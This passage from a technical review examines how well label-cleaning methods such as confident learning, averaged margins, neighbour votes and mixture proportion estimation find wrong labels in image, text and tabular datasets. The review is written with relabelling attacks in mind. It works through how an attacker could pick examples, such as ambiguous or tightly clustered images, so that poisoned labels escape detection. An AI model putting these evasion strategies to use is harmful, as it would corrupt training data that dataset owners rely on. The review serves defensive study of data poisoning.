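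| Real cat | 0.60, 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.13 | −2.09 |

Averaging over all five epochs separates the two images, which the last epoch alone can't do. The final column gives the margin computed from the averaged probabilities, the combination that Pickler and colleagues recommend when the owner knows nothing about the kind of mislabelling. Another variant, Late Stopping, counts how many epochs pass before the network first predicts the given label.

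These methods use in-sample predictions, meaning that the network scores examples it also trains on. Such predictions would ruin confident learning if the network had memorised the labels, but these methods take their signal from the early epochs. They rank the examples but, unlike confident learning, don't estimate how many are mislabelled, so the owner has to choose how many to remove.

The network learns both its features and its predictions from the suspect labels. If it first learns how often dogs carry each label, and only later memorises individual images, a randomly relabelled dog has an early margin of log((1 − r)/r), where r is the share of dogs relabelled. The margin is 2.2 when r is 10%, 0.85 at 30%, 0.2 at 45% and zero at 50%, where relabelled dogs look no different from untouched ones. The ranking can also fail at a given share if the attacker chooses the labels well. BadLabel,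 for example, is designed to make the losses of wrong and correct labels indistinguishable.

### Neighbour votes

A neighbour vote needs no training beyond whatever produced the encoder. For each image, the method finds the k examples with the closest feature vectors. The score is the share of those neighbours whose label differs from the image's own label:

score = (number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label) ÷ k

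A simple rule flags an example when more than half of its neighbours have a different label. The features used to find neighbours can come from a frozen encoder or from a network trained on the suspect labels, and this choice makes a large difference under attack. Pickler and colleagues left out methods that use outside data, partly so that their comparison would also apply in specialised fields with no suitable pretrained model.

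A frozen encoder keeps the wrong labels out of the features, but they still take part in the vote. To see how much this matters, suppose that every dog's 20 nearest neighbours are all dogs, and that each neighbour independently carries the label "cat" with probability r. A relabelled dog is flagged if at least 11 of its neighbours still carry the label "dog". An untouched dog is flagged, wrongly, if at least 11 of them carry the label "cat". The binomial distribution gives both chances, and with 1,000 dogs the results are:

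| Relabelled share r | Recall | Correct dogs flagged | Wrong labels missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 100% | about 0% | 0 of 100 |
| 30% | 95% | 2% | 14 of 300 |
| 45% | 59% | 25% | 184 of 450 |
| 60% | 13% | 76% | 523 of 600 |

The images and features are the same in every row, so each wrong label becomes harder to find only because the labels around it are less reliable. If 50% of the dogs were relabelled, the vote would flag relabelled and correctly labelled dogs equally often. Above 50%, it would flag mostly correctly labelled dogs.

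Using more neighbours helps as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because a larger group is less likely to contain a majority of wrong labels by chance. With 45% of dog images relabelled, using 100 neighbours would raise recall from 59% to about 82% and reduce the share of correctly labelled dogs that are flagged from 25% to about 13%. But a larger group is also more likely to include other classes. If a rare breed has only 30 closely related images, most of the extra votes would come from images of something else.

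An attacker who picks examples deliberately can defeat this vote by changing only a few labels. Suppose that 21 dogs look so alike that each one's 20 nearest neighbours are the other 20. If the attacker relabels 11 of them as cats, each relabelled dog has ten neighbours labelled "cat" and ten labelled "dog", so the rule does not flag it. Each of the other ten dogs has 11 neighbours labelled "cat", so the rule flags all ten, and the owner deletes the only correct labels in the group. The overall relabelled share is 1.1%. If the attacker had chosen the same share at random, the rule would almost certainly flag every changed label.

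### Distance to class averages

The last family of methods summarises each class by the average feature vector of the examples that carry its label. The simplest version scores each example by its distance from the average of its labelled class. A variant compares that distance with the distance to the nearest other class average. More elaborate methods, such as SPECTRE, also model how each class spreads around its average.

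Here too, the wrong labels shift the reference. On a line through the true centres of the two classes in feature space, dogs are at 0 and cats at 1, ignoring the spread within each class. If the classes start out equal in size and a random share r of the dogs is labelled "cat", the average of the images labelled "cat" moves from 1 to 1/(1 + r). At r = 0.3, this average is 0.77, so a relabelled dog is 0.77 away from it and a real cat is 0.23 away. At r = 0.6, the distances are about 0.63 and 0.38, so the gap is narrower but the relabelled dogs are still farther out.

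The relabelled dogs also increase the spread of the class labelled "cat" in the direction that separates dogs from cats, which makes them harder to detect. Many detectors divide a distance by the standard deviation of the class in that direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does, so that an image counts as an outlier only if it is unusual for its class. In this simplified picture, the standard deviation along the line is √r/(1 + r), which puts a relabelled dog 1/√r standard deviations from the average. That is 3.2 at a relabelled share of 10%, enough to stand out, but 1.8 at 30% and 1.5 at 45%. One remedy is to estimate the average and the spread with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outlying points but work best when the outliers are a small minority.

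The variant that compares averages works better when a large share of a class is relabelled at random. Random relabelling removes dogs from the dog class without moving its average, so a relabelled dog remains closest to the "dog" average even at r = 0.6, where the neighbour vote fails badly. An attacker could counter this by relabelling the dogs that most resemble cats, which would move the "cat" average towards those dogs and the "dog" average away from them.

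This family of methods also needs each class to form a single compact group. If most of the dogs are large and a few are chihuahuas, the average describes a large dog, and a correctly labelled chihuahua can be farther from that average than a labrador relabelled as "cat" is from the cat average. A neighbour vote handles the chihuahuas correctly as long as there are enough of them to be one another's neighbours.

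### More random mislabelling makes each wrong label harder to find

A larger attack is easier to notice because it shifts the class counts further from what the owner expects, but each wrong label is harder to find because more of the data used to check it is also mislabelled. In the neighbour-vote example, increasing the number of relabelled dogs from 100 to 450 raises the number that escape detection from practically none to 184.

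Cleaning in several rounds can undo some of this. At a relabelled share of 30%, the first vote would leave 14 wrong labels among about 700 dogs, or 2%, giving a second vote a far more reliable reference. Those 14 would be harder to find than 14 new random errors, though, because the first vote missed them where wrong labels happened to cluster. At 60%, the first vote would leave 523 wrong labels and only 98 correct ones, raising the share of wrong labels among the dogs from 60% to 84%, and another round would raise it further.

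Repeated cleaning can also be slow when each round involves training. Northcutt and colleagues compared confident learning, which makes a single pass, with INCV, which repeats cross-validation. In each round, INCV treats any example whose predicted class differs from its label as an error. INCV took more than 20 hours on CIFAR-10, while confident learning took less than three hours on the same machine, including the final retraining.

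If an attacker relabels a small number of dogs at random, the reference used for cleaning stays almost intact, so cleaning catches most of the wrong labels. Relabelling many dogs at random gets more wrong labels through, but the class counts make the attack obvious. Relabelling dogs that resemble one another avoids this trade-off because it corrupts the reference only where the wrong labels are.

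## How much ordinary mislabelling the methods find

Cleaning methods find most random label errors in an image dataset, even when half of all the labels are wrong. They do much worse on the mistakes people make. On one set of small photographs, the most reliable method missed 6% of the wrong labels when half the labels were random errors, but 23% when only 9% of the labels were wrong and the errors came from human annotators. Whether common tools miss many wrong labels therefore depends more on the type of mislabelling than on its share.

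### Three benchmarks on images

Pickler and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing 25 variants of cleaning methods in 17 settings. Every method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so recall and precision are equal. Their most consistent method was the "averaged margin", the logit margin computed from probabilities averaged over training. For the simulated errors, they first tuned the training on clean labels, which an owner could not do, so those results are probably a little better than an owner would get.

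*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically determines how many images to delete. It scores each image by its neighbours' labels and its distance from the nearest cluster centre, fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores, and deletes the more suspicious group. A second version adds a score for prediction error during training.

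*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called ALED on medical images with two classes. ALED fits a Gaussian to the network features of each class, and flags an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class as under its labelled class.

The table shows some of the results. The confident learning rows from Pickler and colleagues are for pruning by noise rate, cleanlab's default, with cross-validated predictions.

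| Source | Method | Data | Type of mislabelling | Share wrong | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-10 | Random | 20% of each class | 93% | 93% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-10 | Random | 20% of each class | 85% | 85% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent | 20% of each class | 94% | 94% |
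| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent | 20% of each class | 76% | 76% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-100 | Random | 20% of each class | 91% | 91% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-100 | Random | 20% of each class | 62% | 62% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-100 | Class-dependent | 20% of each class | 82% | 82% |
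| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-100 | Class-dependent | 20% of each class | 62% | 62% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-10N | Human | 9% of dataset | 77% | 77% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-10N | Human | 9% of dataset | 58% | 58% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | CIFAR-10N | Human | 40% of dataset | 87% | 87% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | CIFAR-10N | Human | 40% of dataset | 79% | 79% |
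| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | Clothing1M | Web | 38% of dataset | 72% | 72% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | Clothing1M | Web | 38% of dataset | 62% | 62% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Averaged margin | Food-101N | Web | 19% of dataset | 65% | 65% |
| Pickler and colleagues | Confident learning | Food-101N | Web | 19% of dataset | 40% | 40% |
| Fang and colleagues | Cleanlab | CIFAR-10 | Random | 5% of each class | 94% | 53% |
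| Fang and colleagues | Cleanlab | CIFAR-10 | Random | 40% of each class | 90% | 72% |
| Fang and colleagues | Adaptive framework | CIFAR-10 | Random | 5% of each class | 97% | 46% |
| Fang and colleagues | Adaptive framework | CIFAR-10 | Random | 40% of each class | 95% | 96% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Cleanlab | Chest X-rays | Random | 5% of dataset | 42% | 94% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | ALED | Chest X-rays | Random | 5% of dataset | 85% | 84% |

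The CIFAR datasets have classes of equal size, and the simulated errors affect every class at the same rate. A figure of 20% is therefore equally the relabelled share, the contaminated share and the dataset share. In the X-ray test, about 5% of each class changed label, but the contaminated share is higher for the smaller class. Human and web errors affect some classes more than others, so the table gives only their dataset share. Food-101N records whether a label is wrong but not the correct label, so it cannot be used to calculate the relabelled share of any class.

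### Random errors

When the rate of random label errors in CIFAR-10 rose from 20% to 50%, the share of errors that the averaged margin missed fell slightly, from 7% to 6%. This drop doesn't show that the errors became easier to find, because the method flags more images when more labels are wrong, and flagging that many images at random would also catch more of the errors (50% instead of 20%). The number of wrong labels left per 1,000 images rose from 14 to 29, and the share of correct labels flagged by mistake rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

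Cleanlab declined similarly in the tests by Fang and colleagues, although its precision and recall don't make this obvious. As random errors in CIFAR-10 increased from 5% to 40% of each class, its recall barely fell and its precision rose from 53% to 72%, but these figures imply that it flagged about 4% of the correct labels at the lower error rate and 23% at the higher. The share of correct labels flagged by the adaptive framework fell from about 6% to about 3%. Fang and colleagues' explanation is that a large group of wrong labels is easier for the mixture of Gaussians to separate. The comparison is not quite fair to cleanlab, because its predictions came from a lightweight network, while the framework used the large network they ultimately meant to train.

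A method can still work when half the labels are wrong if the errors are random, because they are spread over many classes. If half the dogs in a ten-class dataset receive labels spread evenly over the other nine classes, each wrong label goes to only about 6% of the dogs, and "dog" is still nine times as common as any other label among them. If an attacker instead labels that half "cat", the two labels are equally common. Results on random errors at high rates are therefore very weak evidence of how a method would handle an attack at the same rate.

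Random errors are also hard to find when the underlying task is hard. On seven tabular datasets with 20% random errors, the averaged margin missed between 0.2% and 31% of the wrong labels. It missed the fewest on mushrooms classified as edible or poisonous, and the most on recordings of fetal heart rates. A clustering method missed only 21% on the heart recordings, so Pickler and colleagues are generous in calling the averaged margin near-optimal in all their settings.

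The worst result comes from a breast-imaging dataset in the tests by Chaudhry and colleagues. It has 546 training images, so a 5% error rate means about 27 wrong labels. With pretrained networks, cleanlab found none of them and ALED found at most 7% on average. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little data to learn useful features.

### Errors that all go to one other class

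A relabelling attack usually moves images from one class to one other class. The closest simulation of this is "pair-flip" mislabelling, in which every mislabelled image in a class gets the same wrong label. In the usual version, that label is the next class on the list, so mislabelled cats become deer and mislabelled dogs become frogs. The wrong label depends on the true class, but most of the paired classes do not look alike.

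With ten classes, pair-flip errors were no harder to find with the averaged margin than random errors. With a hundred classes, the averaged margin missed 18% of pair-flip errors, compared with 9% of random errors when the same share of labels was wrong. Confident learning missed about 24% of pair-flip errors with ten classes and 38% with a hundred.

How a method measures disagreement matters far more for pair-flip errors than for random ones. On CIFAR-100, Pickler and colleagues computed both the loss and the margin from the same averaged probabilities. The loss missed 9.8% of the random errors and the margin 9.5%, but for pair-flip errors the shares were 41% and 18%. This is probably because, with a hundred classes, many correctly labelled images have a high loss but a low margin, like the blurry cat in the earlier example.

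The choice of rule within confident learning has similarly large effects:

- The baseline rule, which flags images whose most probable class differs from the label, missed 14% of the random errors on CIFAR-100 but 63% of the pair-flip errors.
- Pruning by noise rate missed 38% of both.

Pruning by noise rate probably does badly on random errors because it estimates a separate count for every pair of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at a 20% error rate each pair has only about one wrong label to count. To pick the better rule, the owner would need to know what type of errors to expect, which is one of the things the owner is trying to find out.

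Cross-validation often made detection worse. The margin averaged over training missed 8% of pair-flip errors on CIFAR-10 when the network scored its own training images, and 19% when it scored only images held out from training. For random errors the difference was less than one percentage point. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this happens because each network in cross-validation trains on less data and because scores from different networks may not be comparable, but they did not test either explanation.

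Confident learning is a partial exception. At the 9% rate in CIFAR-10N, its pruning by noise rate missed 42% of the annotators' mistakes with held-out predictions and 77% without them. A lack of held-out predictions may also explain some of cleanlab's poor results against ALED. On chest X-rays, with one type of network, cleanlab found 70% of the wrong labels when the network was trained from scratch but only 16.5% when it was pretrained. Chaudhry and colleagues do not say whether cleanlab received held-out predictions. If it did not, a pretrained network that quickly memorised the wrong labels would produce roughly this result, and the comparison would understate what cleanlab can do.

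### Human and web errors

CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images with new labels from three annotators per image. One version uses the majority label, which is wrong for 9% of the images. Another uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one, which raises the error rate to 40%. Because the images and the network are the same as in the simulated tests, CIFAR-10N provides the best-controlled comparison available of human and artificial errors.

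At the 40% rate, the averaged margin missed 13% of the human errors. It missed 6% to 7% of random errors at 20% and 50%, so it missed human errors about twice as often at a comparable rate. In the majority labels, it missed 23% of the errors, or about 21 wrong labels in every 1,000 images. This is partly because the method had fewer flags to place. A majority vote also removes one annotator's mistake if the other two get the label right, so the errors that remain are more likely to be on images that confuse most people.

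Two datasets collected from the web give similar results. Food-101N has 101 classes and an error rate close to 20%, so it is roughly comparable to the simulated tests on CIFAR-100. The averaged margin missed 35% of its wrong labels, compared with 18% of the pair-flip errors and 9% of the random errors on CIFAR-100. The photographs and networks also differ, so the web errors can't account for the whole gap. On Clothing1M, where 38% of the labels are wrong, the method missed 28% of the wrong ones.

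Checking some labels by hand to tune the method hardly helps. Pickler and colleagues used the truth about 10% of the training labels to choose which part of training each method should average over. This lowered the averaged margin's miss rate on the majority labels by one percentage point. They conclude that it is better to check the images that the method flags.

An attacker whose label changes resembled honest annotators' mistakes could expect roughly a quarter of them to remain after a good cleaning pass, and more than 40% to remain after cleanlab's default rule. This assumes the attacker can find enough images that could plausibly be mislabelled in the class they want to relabel, which we cannot tell from the overall error rates.

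### Deciding how many labels to delete

Pickler and colleagues told every method how many labels were wrong. Without that information, methods can go wrong in either direction.

On ImageNet-100, a collection of about 130,000 photographs in a hundred classes, the adaptive framework flagged far too many images. When 5% of the labels were wrong, it found 99% of them, but only 20% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Deleting every flagged image would have removed about a quarter of the dataset. Cleanlab found 83% of the wrong labels, and deleting the images it flagged would have removed about 16% of the dataset. The framework's recall on ImageNet-100 was above 97% throughout, apart from one reported value of 68% that looks like a misprint, since the accuracy and precision reported with it imply 98%. Fang and colleagues retrained networks on the cleaned data and found that accuracy sometimes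 fell when few labels had been wrong, probably because cleaning had removed useful but difficult images.

In the medical tests, cleanlab flagged too few labels. Nearly all its flags on the chest X-rays were correct, but it found only 42% of the wrong labels with one pretrained network and 16.5% with another. Its AUPRC was often close to ALED's, which means that many of the wrong labels it missed were near the top of its ranking, and removing more images would have caught them. The cut-off made cleaning less effective. With 10% of the X-rays mislabelled, cleaning with cleanlab and retraining reduced test errors by 6%, compared with 34% for ALED.

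One way to choose a cut-off is to try several and keep the one that produces the most accurate model. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, using a benchmark that involved training about three million models. It worked when they measured accuracy on clean validation labels. When the validation labels came from the same source as the training labels, the cut-off selected this way usually deleted nothing, because a model that has learned the errors also does well on a validation set containing them. An owner who took both sets from an attacker would presumably be misled in the same way.

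### Text and tables

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on images. In *AQuA* (2023), Goswami, Sanil and colleagues counted more than 50 recent papers on wrong labels, of which fewer than 15 used text, seven used tables and one used time series. To fill this gap, they built a benchmark with four methods, including confident learning and a neighbour vote, and 17 datasets, including film reviews and tweets labelled for hate speech.

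The benchmark by George and colleagues has ten text datasets and nine tabular ones. Most of its wrong labels come from rules, such as one that marks any message containing a certain phrase as spam. Companies often use such rules where labelling by hand is expensive. The rules make mistakes where they conflict or fit the data badly, so the chance of an error depends on the example. Between 3% and 50% of the rule-made labels are wrong, depending on the dataset.

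For comparison, George and colleagues also started with the correct labels and replaced 30% of them at random. They found that deleting suspicious examples and retraining usually worked less well on the rules' errors than on the random ones. Unequal error rates could explain some of the difference. A random replacement is sometimes correct by chance, so only about 15% of the labels in a two-class dataset end up wrong. By this estimate, the rules made more errors than the random process in 13 of the 19 datasets.

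More importantly, a method's success on random errors did not clearly predict its success on the rules' errors. This undermines the common practice of choosing a cleaning method by its score on random errors. Most of the high figures in the table above come from tests on random errors.

For text, the benchmark shows that cleaning is useful but not how many wrong labels it finds. George and colleagues measured AUROC and the retrained model's loss, not recall or precision. Correcting the 10% of labels that a method rated least reliable produced a better final model on most datasets than correcting a random 10%, but no method was best on every dataset. How well a method ranked the wrong labels correlated only mildly with how good the final model was. George and colleagues did not study poisoning attacks.

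### What these results imply for one relabelled class

None of these benchmarks deliberately mislabels only one class, as an attacker might. The pair-flip tests are the best substitute, because within each class the errors look like those of an attack with a relabelled share of 20%. The main difference is that in an attack, the owner has to search through many more correct labels to find the wrong ones.

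Suppose an attacker relabels 200 of the 1,000 dogs as cats in the invented dataset of 10,000 images, and each method finds wrong labels and flags correct ones at the same rates as in the pair-flip tests on CIFAR-10. The averaged margin would find about 188 of the 200 wrong labels and miss 12, but it would also flag about 150 correct labels, so its precision would be 56% instead of 94%. Confident learning would find about 152, miss 48, and flag about 580 correct labels, for a precision of 21%. With its error rates from CIFAR-100, the averaged margin would miss 35.

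The real numbers could be better or worse than this. Here 98% of the labels are right, whereas in a pair-flip test a fifth of the labels in every class are wrong, so the network should learn better features and produce fewer false alarms. But in the pair-flip test, other animals wrongly labelled "dog" give confident learning room for error that it lacks here. With ideal probabilities, a relabelled dog clears the dog threshold by 0.12 in that test and only just reaches it here.

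Relabelling also shrinks the source class. George and colleagues found that most methods delete a larger fraction of small classes than of large ones, so cleaning could remove many of the remaining correctly labelled dogs.

Pickler and colleagues ran pair-flip only at 20%, so their results do not show how quickly detection worsens as a one-way attack approaches half the class. They do report an extreme case that arose without an attacker, a Clothing1M class with 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most methods did no better on it than random guessing. If those counts refer to images carrying the class's label, 89% of them are mislabelled. An attacker could not reach that share by relabelling one class as another of the same size, since labelling every dog "cat" would make only half of the "cat" labels wrong. The source class would have to be about eight times as large as the target class.

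## What no detector can find: overlapping classes and natural errors

A better cleaning method would find some of the wrong labels that current methods miss, but no method can find all of them. If an attacker relabels as cats only those dogs whose features match those of real cats, nothing in the features or labels separates the relabelled dogs from the cats. How much an owner can learn about a contaminated class therefore depends on how the attacker chose the examples. It also depends on how many labels were already wrong, because a few extra errors are hard to notice in a class that already has many.

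### Estimating the contaminated share

Write P_A for the distribution of features among true dogs, P_B for the distribution among true cats, and c for the contaminated share of the images labelled "cat". If the attacker chose the dogs at random, the images labelled "cat" are a mixture:

P_mix = (1 − c) P_B + c P_A

The owner has a sample of P_mix. The images still labelled "dog" are a sample of P_A, because random relabelling makes the dog class smaller without changing its make-up. Estimating c from these two samples is called mixture proportion estimation.

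The samples alone don't determine c, however large they are. If 16% of the images labelled "cat" look like dogs, they might be relabelled dogs or real cats that look like dogs, so c = 0 always fits. To determine c, the owner has to assume something about real cats. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) assume irreducibility in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*. P_B is irreducible with respect to P_A if it can't be split into a scaled-down copy of P_A plus something else. Roughly, this means there is some kind of dog image that almost no real cat resembles.

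Under this assumption, c is the smallest value of the ratio P_mix / P_A over all kinds of dog image. The ratio is exactly c for kinds that include no real cats, because every such image labelled "cat" is a relabelled dog, and real cats raise the ratio above c for all other kinds.

A small example has three kinds of image and a contaminated share of 0.2:

| | Unmistakable dogs | Could be either | Unmistakable cats |
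| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True dogs (P_A) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| True cats (P_B) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Labelled "cat", dogs relabelled at random | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Labelled "cat", only ambiguous dogs relabelled | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With random relabelling, the ratio is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2 for unmistakable dogs and 0.20 / 0.20 = 1 for ambiguous animals. The smaller ratio, 0.2, is the right answer.

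Honest mistakes usually go in both directions, and the method can handle that too. Suppose that 20% of the images labelled "cat" are dogs and 10% of those labelled "dog" are cats. The images labelled "dog" then have the distribution (0.72, 0.20, 0.08). The smallest ratio of "cat" to "dog" is a = 0.16 / 0.72 ≈ 0.222, and the smallest ratio of "dog" to "cat" is b = 0.08 / 0.64 = 0.125. Neither is a contaminated share, because both samples are now impure, but Blanchard and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this:

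contaminated share of "cat" = a(1 − b) ÷ (1 − ab) = 0.2

Swapping a and b gives 0.1 for "dog". The correction requires each class to be irreducible with respect to the other, and the two contaminated shares to add up to less than 1. Without the second condition, the data would fit equally well with the class names exchanged.

Real images don't come sorted into three kinds, and taking the smallest of many ratios is risky in a finite sample. Suppose an owner divides 1,000 dogs into 100 groups of ten similar images, and an attacker has relabelled 20% of the dogs at random. The chance that a given group contains no relabelled dog is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so around 11 groups would have a ratio of zero unless they also contained real cats. The estimator that Blanchard and colleagues analyse adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio, so it is likely to overestimate c rather than underestimate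 it. It converges to the right value as the sample grows, but no estimator can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for all pairs of classes. If some kinds of dog look like no cat, the error shrinks roughly as the square root of (log n)/n, where n is the number of examples.

### Relabelling only the ambiguous dogs

Blanchard and colleagues cover errors that depend only on the true class, and explicitly exclude feature-dependent and adversarial errors. In the last row of the table, which shows an excluded case, the contaminated share is still 0.2, but every relabelled dog comes from the ambiguous group. The ratio among unmistakable dogs is therefore 0 / 0.80, so the estimate is zero despite the contamination.

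If an attacker relabels every ambiguous dog as a cat, no estimator can reliably detect the attack from the features and labels alone. When a fifth of each class is ambiguous, the attacker needs at least 1.25 times as many dogs as cats to reach a contaminated share of 0.2 this way. Suppose there are 1,250 dogs, 250 of them ambiguous, and 1,000 cats, 200 of them ambiguous. After the attack, the dataset has 1,000 unmistakable dogs labelled "dog" and 1,250 images labelled "cat", of which 450 are ambiguous. A clean dataset would look the same if it had 1,000 dogs that never resemble cats and 1,250 cats, 450 of which resemble dogs. A detector that reads only these features and labels gives the same output for both datasets, so it must either miss the attack or raise a false alarm on the clean data.

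The owner may still detect the attack by checking the dog class. A fifth of all dogs are ambiguous, but no image labelled "dog" is, so an owner who has a trusted sample of dogs, or an earlier delivery from another supplier, would notice that a whole kind of dog is missing. The attacker can reduce this risk by relabelling only half of the ambiguous dogs. The contaminated share is then about 11%, and 11% of the images labelled "dog" are ambiguous, compared with 20% of all dogs. With a trusted sample of 100 dogs, that difference is only about two standard deviations.

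The number of ambiguous dogs depends on the encoder's features as well as on the animals. A better encoder may separate dogs and cats that a weaker one confuses, and a person looking at the original photograph may easily tell them apart. Dey and Islam's count of inconspicuous relabellings on CIFAR-10 in effect measures how much the classes overlap in one encoder's features. Some overlap remains with any encoder, particularly in images of 32 by 32 pixels. But if neither a person nor a model can identify the animal in an image, it is less clear what harm the wrong label does.

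### When some cats look like every kind of dog

Irreducibility can also fail without an attacker, and then the estimate is too high. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that if k is the largest share of P_B that could be a copy of P_A, the method returns c + (1 − c)k instead of the true value c.

Suppose that 4% of cats look like unmistakable dogs, so that P_B is (0.04, 0.20, 0.76). Then k = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. With a true contaminated share of 0.2, the estimate is 0.24, which is close enough for most purposes. On a clean dataset, however, the estimate is 0.05, so the owner would wrongly conclude that one "cat" label in 20 is incorrect.

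Trusted labels for one kind of image are enough to correct this. In the contaminated dataset, an expert who checks the images labelled "cat" that look like unmistakable dogs would find that 83% of them are dogs. Multiplying the original estimate of 0.24 by 0.83 gives a corrected estimate of 0.2. In the clean dataset, the expert would find no dogs, so the corrected estimate would be zero. Zhu and colleagues also prove that correcting with a rough upper bound on the expert's percentage never makes the estimate worse.

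The correction is useful for a vendor's careless mistakes, which occur in both easy and hard images. It doesn't help against an attacker who relabels only ambiguous dogs, because the expert would be checking images the attacker didn't relabel.

### Where wrong labels outnumber correct ones

An attacker can also hide wrong labels among images that look nothing like the target class, if enough similar images carry the same wrong label. The basic limit is the point at which the correct label stops being the most common. Suppose a share e of a class has wrong labels, spread evenly over s other classes. The correct label has a share of 1 − e and each wrong one has e/s, so the correct label is the most common as long as e is below s/(s + 1). Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this threshold the tipping point. With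 ten classes and random errors, s is 9 and the tipping point is 90%. If all the wrong labels go to one class, as in a typical relabelling attack, it is 50%.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 broadly fit this. They added errors to every class, cleaned the data with cleanlab, and measured how accurately the retrained network classified correctly labelled test images:

| Share of labels changed | Accuracy, errors go to one similar class | Accuracy, errors spread over five similar classes |
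| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88% | 89% |
| 40% | 83% | 87% |
| 60% | 22% | 82% |
| 80% | 5% | 51% |

The collapse comes between 40% and 60% when all the errors go to one class. It comes at a much higher percentage when they are spread over five classes, where the tipping point is 83%.

Wrong labels are also easier to detect when they are spread over many classes, as in the earlier tests with random errors. In *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions*, Ortego, Arazo and colleagues (2019) plotted the training losses of correct and wrong labels on 100 classes of shrunken ImageNet photographs. The two sets of losses separated better when 80% of the labels were wrong at random than when 50% were wrong in a way that imitated how trained networks confuse classes.

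An attacker doesn't have to reach the tipping point for a whole class. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) shows that when the true classes don't overlap, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if and only if the correct label is the most likely label for every input. In the earlier example, where 250 of the 10,000 images are dogs of one breed, relabelling 130 of those dogs as cats is enough to break this condition, at a relabelled share of 13% and a dataset share of 1.3%.

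If the classes overlap, the requirement is stricter. To protect the best classifier whatever the overlap, the wrong labels for each input must be spread evenly over all the other classes. An attack that relabels dogs as cats never meets this condition when there are more than two classes. With only two classes, the spread is automatically even, but the errors must then be equally frequent in both directions. This is why relabelling 20% of dogs as cats moved the decision boundary in the two-class calculation at the start, even though most dogs kept their labels.

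Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the harm from such errors. Suppose the noisy labels favour the wrong class for a fraction q of all inputs. With K classes, no learning method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than (1 − 1/K)q above the best possible. For the breed, q is 2.5%, so with ten classes this bound is 2.25 percentage points. It describes the worst case over all possible datasets. A method that makes a further assumption, such as that all breeds of dog belong to the same class, can sometimes do better, and the labels of the other dogs would then help to expose the attack. A few trusted labels for the breed would help even more.

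### How much harm feature-dependent errors do

Oyen and colleagues argue that label errors can do damage far below the tipping point when they depend on the image. In their analysis, the most harmful errors are on images that clearly belong to their class, such as a dog that looks nothing like a cat. Wrong labels on these images can create a new boundary in the middle of the class, while wrong labels near the existing boundary can only shift it a little.

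They tested this on artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, with 100 training examples per class. Mislabelling the clearest examples significantly lowered a small neural network's accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Mislabelling randomly chosen examples of a class as one other class did little harm until about 50% of the labels were wrong. With ten classes, cleanlab improved the results at an error rate of 10% but made little difference at higher rates.

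Their results on images are much weaker. Averaged over four methods for coping with wrong labels and three degrees of spread, feature-dependent errors lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points more than class-dependent ones at a 20% error rate, and by one point more at 40%. However, they chose images by a crude measure of visual similarity and did not look for the most harmful ones.

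Human mistakes provide better evidence. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the CIFAR-10N labels used in the previous section. It compared them with artificial labels that had the same number of errors between each pair of classes, but placed at random within each class. A standard network reached 92.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels, 92.1% with 9% artificial errors, and 87.8% with the annotators' own 9%. The human errors therefore reduced accuracy about six times as much. Several methods designed for noisy labels removed most or all of this difference, and on CIFAR-100 it was small to begin with.

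An attacker's wrong labels on ambiguous images cannot be detected from the features, but each moves the boundary only where the classes already overlap. Wrong labels on clear images can do more damage, but they have to outnumber the correct labels around them to escape detection by a neighbour vote, and anyone who looks at the images will see the error at once. Neither result directly covers backdoor attacks.

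### How many labels are wrong without an attack

An attacker's changes are easier to hide in a dataset that already has many errors. The best-known measurements of such errors come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). They ran confident learning on ten datasets that researchers use to test models, then showed the flagged examples to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

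| Dataset | Contents | Flags that workers confirmed | Share of labels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
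| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
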